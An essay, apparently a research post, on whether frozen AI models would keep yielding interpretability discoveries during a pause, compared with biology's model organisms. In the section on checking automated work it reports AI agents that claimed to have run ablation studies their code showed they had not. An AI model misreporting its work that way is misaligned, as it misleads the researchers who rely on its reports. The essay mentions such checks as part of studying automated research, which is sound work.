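The case for expecting discoveries from existing AI models during a pause relies on a comparison with worms, flies and yeast. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Old organisms kept yielding discoveries because new tools arrived.
2. The tools had been the limit, not the organisms.
3. Frozen models also contain much that present tools miss.
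4. New tools would keep arriving without new frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time.
5. The findings would help researchers align later systems, or get them to do reliably what people intend.

The history of biology is direct evidence for the first two premises but only an analogy for the other three.

### What the history of biology supports

Some discoveries clearly depended on a new tool. Nobody saw MinD moving between the ends of *E. coli* until GFP made it visible, and no laboratory could have compared sister cells across the whole worm embryo without single-cell sequencing. But Fire and Mello needed no new equipment to discover RNA interference, and the search for the worm's cell-death genes began with an idea. The evidence is also thinner than a list of five tools suggests, because four of them relied on sequencing and because the organisms people still write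 about are the ones researchers kept using.

Tools were not always the limit on research either. They were the limit for many yeast genes, because losing one of these genes had no visible effect that a search for mutants could have detected. In other cases the obstacle was the organism, as when nuclear transplants failed in sea urchin eggs a few years before they worked in frog eggs. Sometimes it was cost, as with sequencing whole genomes.

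A defensible version of the two biological premises is that there was often more to learn about well-studied organisms than the existing tools could reveal. That is enough reason to re-examine frozen models, but not enough to predict what anyone will find in them.

### Nothing left to open up

The strongest objection to the comparison is that biology's new tools mostly gave researchers access to what they could not reach before, whereas anyone with a frozen model's file has had that access since training ended.

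| Tool in biology | What it gave access to | Counterpart in a frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | Every letter of the genome | Reading every weight |
| GFP | Where and when a protein appears in a living cell | Recording any activation on any input |
| RNA interference | The effect of silencing a gene | Ablation during a run |
| CRISPR | An exact change to the DNA | An exact change to a weight |
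| Single-cell methods | Gene activity in each cell separately | Each neuron's activation separately |

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that access to neural networks' internals is a reason for optimism about alignment. She called the networks white boxes because people can inspect and change everything inside them at almost no cost, whereas most of the activity in a living brain is inaccessible.

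The same fact is a problem for anyone hoping that old models will yield a series of discoveries. If Brenner had started work on the worm with all five tools, biologists might have made most of the same discoveries, but they would not have had to wait decades for each new kind of access. Researchers have had every kind of access to GPT-2 since 2019, so a lack of access can't explain what they still don't know about it.

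### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how useful complete access is by treating a computer chip as a model organism. The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had removed its casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) were connected. The resulting simulator was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and it produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering every transistor and wire.

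Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could apply standard methods from brain research and check the results against how the chip works.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each transistor in turn and see whether the games still start | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped one or two | No transistor belongs to a game; transistors form general parts, such as circuits that add numbers |
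| Relate each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors tracked brightness closely | The five shown as examples had no direct role in setting it |
| Infer which regions of the chip influence one another | Some links were right, but in Pitfall one register, the accumulator, seemed not to affect the others | It does affect them |
| Reduce the activity of all the transistors to six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they say little about how the chip processes information |

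The first experiment most resembles ablation in a neural network, and its result is the easiest to misread. A researcher who didn't know the chip could have reported a set of "Donkey Kong transistors", with causal evidence for each one. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion grossly misleading and doubt that it would hold for other games. None of the methods revealed how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions, which electrical engineering students routinely learn.

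AI researchers have some advantages over Jonas and Kording. Their simulator was too slow to run the games for long, so the data covered only how the games start up. They suggest that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as the same sum. Interpretability researchers can do something similar, for example by giving GPT-2 small two sentences that differ only in a name.

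But the chip was easier to understand in another way, because a small team designed it in separate parts and gave each part a name. Nobody designed the inside of a language model, and there may be no equally tidy description of it.

### Reading is not understanding

The microprocessor study is also the best reply to the objection about access. Jonas and Kording had all the data and still did not get an explanation, so having all the data about a frozen model doesn't mean nothing is left to discover. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program, the long string of ones and zeros that a computer runs. Anyone who has the program can read every digit, but working out what it does takes a lot of reverse engineering.

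*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a set of networks published by the Alignment Research Center, each with between 8 and 1,408 parameters and trained to perform a simple algorithmic task. The largest one that the Center's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next largest on which they spent substantial effort has 432, few enough to fit on a page, and they have not managed to understand it fully. Full understanding is a demanding standard, and researchers understand parts of much larger networks, but lack of access clearly isn't why the Center's researchers fell short here.

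Researchers therefore need a better method of analysis, and such a method is also a tool. A sparse autoencoder rearranges activations that were already available into a form that people can study. In GPT-2 small, this made it practical to survey what all 144 attention heads do.

This reply has two weaknesses. First, it can make the argument empty, because if every new way of thinking counts as a tool, discoveries follow new tools by definition. The year-before test prevents this by ruling out findings such as the V-shape explanation of the cat-and-car neuron, where only the idea was missing.

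Researchers may often lack the idea they need. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells a joke by Yuri Lazebnik about how different people would study a radio. An engineer traces the parts, draws a circuit diagram and understands the radio, while a biologist gets a hundred radios, snips one transistor out of each and listens for odd noises. Jonas and Kording had the engineer's diagram, but the methods they tested made no use of what an engineer knows about adders and registers. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that AI research has a similar gap, since it lacks a clear account of what the units of computation in a network are.

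The second weakness is that biology offers little evidence about tools that only analyse data. The large bursts of research followed new ways to measure or alter living things. The closest biological parallels to using a sparse autoencoder are smaller cases, such as the reanalysis of the data on worm larvae or the tracing of the male worm's tail from old images. These show that old data can yield new results, but they are a much weaker precedent than GFP or CRISPR.

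AI agents could change this by providing cheap labour. A person could read the text that activates one neuron, but not the text for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Agents now do much of this reading. They may be the closest thing in AI to the cheap sequencing that reopened yeast research, although relying on them makes the argument depend on capable models.

### How much present tools miss

Current tools leave a lot unexplained. A model's predictions get worse when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's real activations. Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the usual way of reporting this makes the damage look small.

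Suppose a model's loss is 3.0, rises to 10 when a researcher sets the activations to zero, and is 3.2 when the researcher replaces them with the reconstruction. The reconstruction has recovered 6.8 of the 7 points, or 97%. But the last few tenths of a point are the hardest to remove in training. If reaching a loss of 3.0 takes ten times as much computing power as reaching 3.2, the model with the reconstruction performs like one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of 2024 usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that it is difficult to convert loss into computing power accurately, though he seemed to accept the main point.

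A model can also contain knowledge that ordinary use does not bring out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, noted that people routinely discover capabilities in large models years after training. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, looked for facts that a language model stores in its weights but fails to recall when asked. By inserting an activation pattern adapted from a second model, they got the first model to produce 18% of these facts, which its own activations had failed to retrieve.

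The unexplained part may still not make sense to people. An autoencoder's errors might contain important circuits, or they might consist of millions of small statistical patterns with no summary shorter than the weights. Some apparent discoveries will also be false. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. They point out that brain research went through a similar reassessment after different groups reached different conclusions from the same data.

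Frozen models therefore probably contain much that current tools miss, but the evidence that better tools would lead to a series of important discoveries is much weaker.

### Tools during a pause

Many interpretability tools do not require a frontier model. Researchers can train sparse autoencoders, visualise neurons and switch off components with modest computers and ordinary software. Cheng and colleagues used a standard calculation, a rotation and a single change of scale, to adapt one model's activation patterns to another. A pause in frontier training would not stop people from inventing more methods like these.

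Other tools depend heavily on recent models. GPT-4 wrote the neuron descriptions in 2023, and AI agents wrote those for Qwen in 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's frontier models, the 17,253 raw weights of a small game-playing network. Astra identified the game as Breakout without any other tools.

They also asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small public language model, better at mathematics. According to its documentation, the model can get stuck in loops while reasoning. Astra found that a fault in the weights caused the loops and corrected it by editing 0.016% of the weights, or roughly 128,000 numbers. The model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The corrected model is a new strain, but Astra found the fault in the original weights.

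Lazebnik judged whether someone understands a radio by whether they can fix it. By that standard, Astra understood something about Qwen that Qwen's developers had apparently missed. People would learn from this only if Astra could also explain the fault in a way they could check.

The experiment supports both sides. This tool would not exist if a pause had begun before anyone trained GPT-6 Astra, but if one began now, researchers would keep Astra and could use it on every older model with public weights. A pause stops progress in the models used as tools as well as in the models under study, so a later pause would start with better tools.

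The remaining question is whether existing models are good enough. tsogt asserts in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* that weaker models can interpret larger ones. Choi and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a small model to describe neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on automatic measures it did about as well as a human expert. Existing models would also become more useful as chips get cheaper, because models do better work when they can make more attempts and do more checking. Belrose raised this in 2023 as a danger of pausing, but for interpretability it would be an advantage.

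Checking the work is a bigger obstacle. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes AI agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they had not. The speaker's framework has other agents check whether a study followed its plan, whether its experiments can be repeated and whether its findings extend to new cases. The speaker concedes that nobody yet has good tools for evaluating the agents that do the checking. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* predicts that automation will work for interpretability to the extent that software can verify the results, and that it may help only with safety problems whose goals are precisely specified.

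Software can check a claim such as "this neuron responds to Colorado" by testing whether it predicts new activations. It is much harder to check automatically whether a circuit really causes a model's behaviour. A more capable model might help, but so might better tests, which researchers can develop without such a model.

The argument also depends on what is paused. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train a model to answer questions about another model. It would learn first from a large collection of experiments on that model, then from questions with verified answers, and finally to answer questions in plain language. A ban on general improvements in AI might allow this, but a ban on all large training runs might not. The plan is a good test of any proposed pause, because blocking it would rule out one of the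 more promising ways to learn from frozen models.

### Whether the findings would carry over

In 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model, people worried about AI risk disagreed about whether studying existing models would be enough. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the best models available. This was one of his reasons for thinking the world should ideally pause, perhaps for decades. That pause would have stopped people from improving AI's general capabilities and building more hardware for large training runs, but would have let them keep improving AI for some specific purposes. He was less sure about the partial pause he thought more likely in practice. He disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

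Belrose argued that a pause would make alignment research worse, because it would force people to test their ideas on models no more powerful than GPT-4. She cited the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020 as a kind of natural pause. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on then, so they mostly worked on theory, and in her view most of that work achieved little.

That history is a poor guide to a pause today, because researchers before 2020 had nothing suitable to study, while researchers in a pause would have dozens of powerful models. Belrose's more general point, that theories go wrong without experiments to correct them, applies only partly to these researchers, since they could still experiment on existing models.

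Nobody imposed a pause, and later events partly supported both Karnofsky and Belrose. Karnofsky was right that researchers could still learn more from the models of 2023 and earlier, as the later work on GPT-2 and InceptionV1 shows, although the findings were modest and none solved an alignment problem. Belrose was right that some questions needed newer models. For example, Steinhardt wants to know whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer or only justifies an answer already reached. That question became far more pressing after 2023, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Researchers confined to GPT-4 could have studied only a limited version of it.

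The models available during a pause have also changed. A pause in late 2026 would leave researchers with models that can diagnose a fault in another network by reading its weights. Belrose's objection weakens as existing models improve, but it never disappears, because the systems people most want to align will always be ones that do not exist yet.

Researchers can measure whether findings carry over from one model to another. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues ask a language model for the capital of Germany, and it answers "Berlin". They then take the activations that a second model produces at the word "France", rotate and rescale them, and put them in place of the first model's activations at "Germany". The first model now answers "Paris".

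Across 12 models from eight families, this kind of swap worked in a median of 41% of cases. Using the first model's own activations for "France" worked in only 55%, so most of the effect that could have transferred between models did. Passing the pattern through a third model made almost no difference. Models from different developers therefore seem to represent such facts in closely related ways. This partly answers Hardalupas's worry that neural networks have no shared ancestry to justify generalising from one to another.

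Simple facts are an easy case, however, and the largest of the 12 models had only 27 billion weights. The experiment does not show that a hidden goal or a habit of deceiving evaluators would look the same in two models, let alone in a much more capable one. Induction heads are a case of transfer across sizes. Elhage and colleagues found them in tiny two-layer models in 2021, and researchers have since studied them in GPT-2 small. This is encouraging for basic mechanisms that every language model needs, but a behaviour that appears only in more capable systems may have no counterpart in the older model.

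The best test of the last premise would be to use an old model to predict something about a newer one before studying the newer one. Researchers could find a circuit in a model from 2024, write down which components of a 2026 model should do the same job and what should happen when they are switched off, and then run the experiment. A good record of such predictions would support the premise much more strongly than any number of discoveries about old models alone.

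### Who can open the old weights

All of this assumes that researchers can obtain the models. Henry (2026) explains in *Three Ideas and a Black Box* that looking inside a model requires its weights, so outside researchers work on public families such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. Public weights are easy to preserve because anyone can copy the file. Researchers also need software that runs the weights correctly, as Gorton found with InceptionV1.

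Takehi and colleagues could use GPT-6 Astra, a private model, as a tool, but they could study the inside only of models whose weights they had. The 2023 debate was about what people could learn from GPT-4, but OpenAI had not released its weights, so only people with the company's permission could have examined them. testingthewaters notes that outsiders can't tell whether methods that work on public models also work on private ones, though some of the work probably carries over.

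Companies may keep their old models without giving researchers access to them. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This prevents an irreversible loss, but researchers can make discoveries from a preserved model only if they are allowed to study it.

Yet safety concerns also give companies a good reason to guard the weights of their best models. Karnofsky warned that someone who obtained a model's weights might later use new techniques to make it more dangerous, without training another from scratch. One compromise is to let outsiders work inside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic, which he heads, has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access similar to employees'. But their job is to judge whether the company's safety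 practices are adequate, which may not include months of open-ended research on an old model.

A company could also release its older models once public ones have overtaken them, because the extra risk would then be small. Until that happens, most researchers in a pause would study the best public models rather than the stronger ones that companies keep private.

### Six weeks and several years

In biology, years usually passed between a tool's first use and the results that made it famous. Work on neural networks is faster, partly because an experiment can take minutes and researchers don't have to wait for organisms to grow.

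| Tool | First use | A later result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 1977 | First complete yeast chromosome, 1992 | 15 years |
| GFP | 1994 | MinD's movement in *E. coli*, 1999 | 5 years |
| RNA interference | 1998 | Genome-wide screen in the worm, 2003 | 5 years |
| CRISPR | 2012 | Cell family trees in zebrafish, 2016 | 4 years |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023, on a small language model | Survey of GPT-2 small's attention heads, 2024 | 1 year |

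Researchers usually kept making discoveries with a new tool after its first big result. In 2023, 29 years after Chalfie's experiment, they were still learning new things about the worm's nervous system with fluorescent sensors.

Anthropic's recent delay is far shorter. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants companies to slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei says the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. One commenter on that page asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining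 and planned to spend the time on later stages anyway.

The six-week delay is much shorter than the year that sparse autoencoders took to produce the survey of attention heads, or the five years between the discovery of RNA interference and the genome-wide worm screen. Other AI research also continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The group believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement.

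Earlier moratoria give little idea of how long a pause would last. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, while Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a permanent exit. The length matters because in a pause of a few months, researchers would mostly apply the tools they already have, and could learn a lot by doing so. They would need to invent new tools only if the pause lasted for years, and by then the systems they hoped to align might be very different from the models they had been studying.
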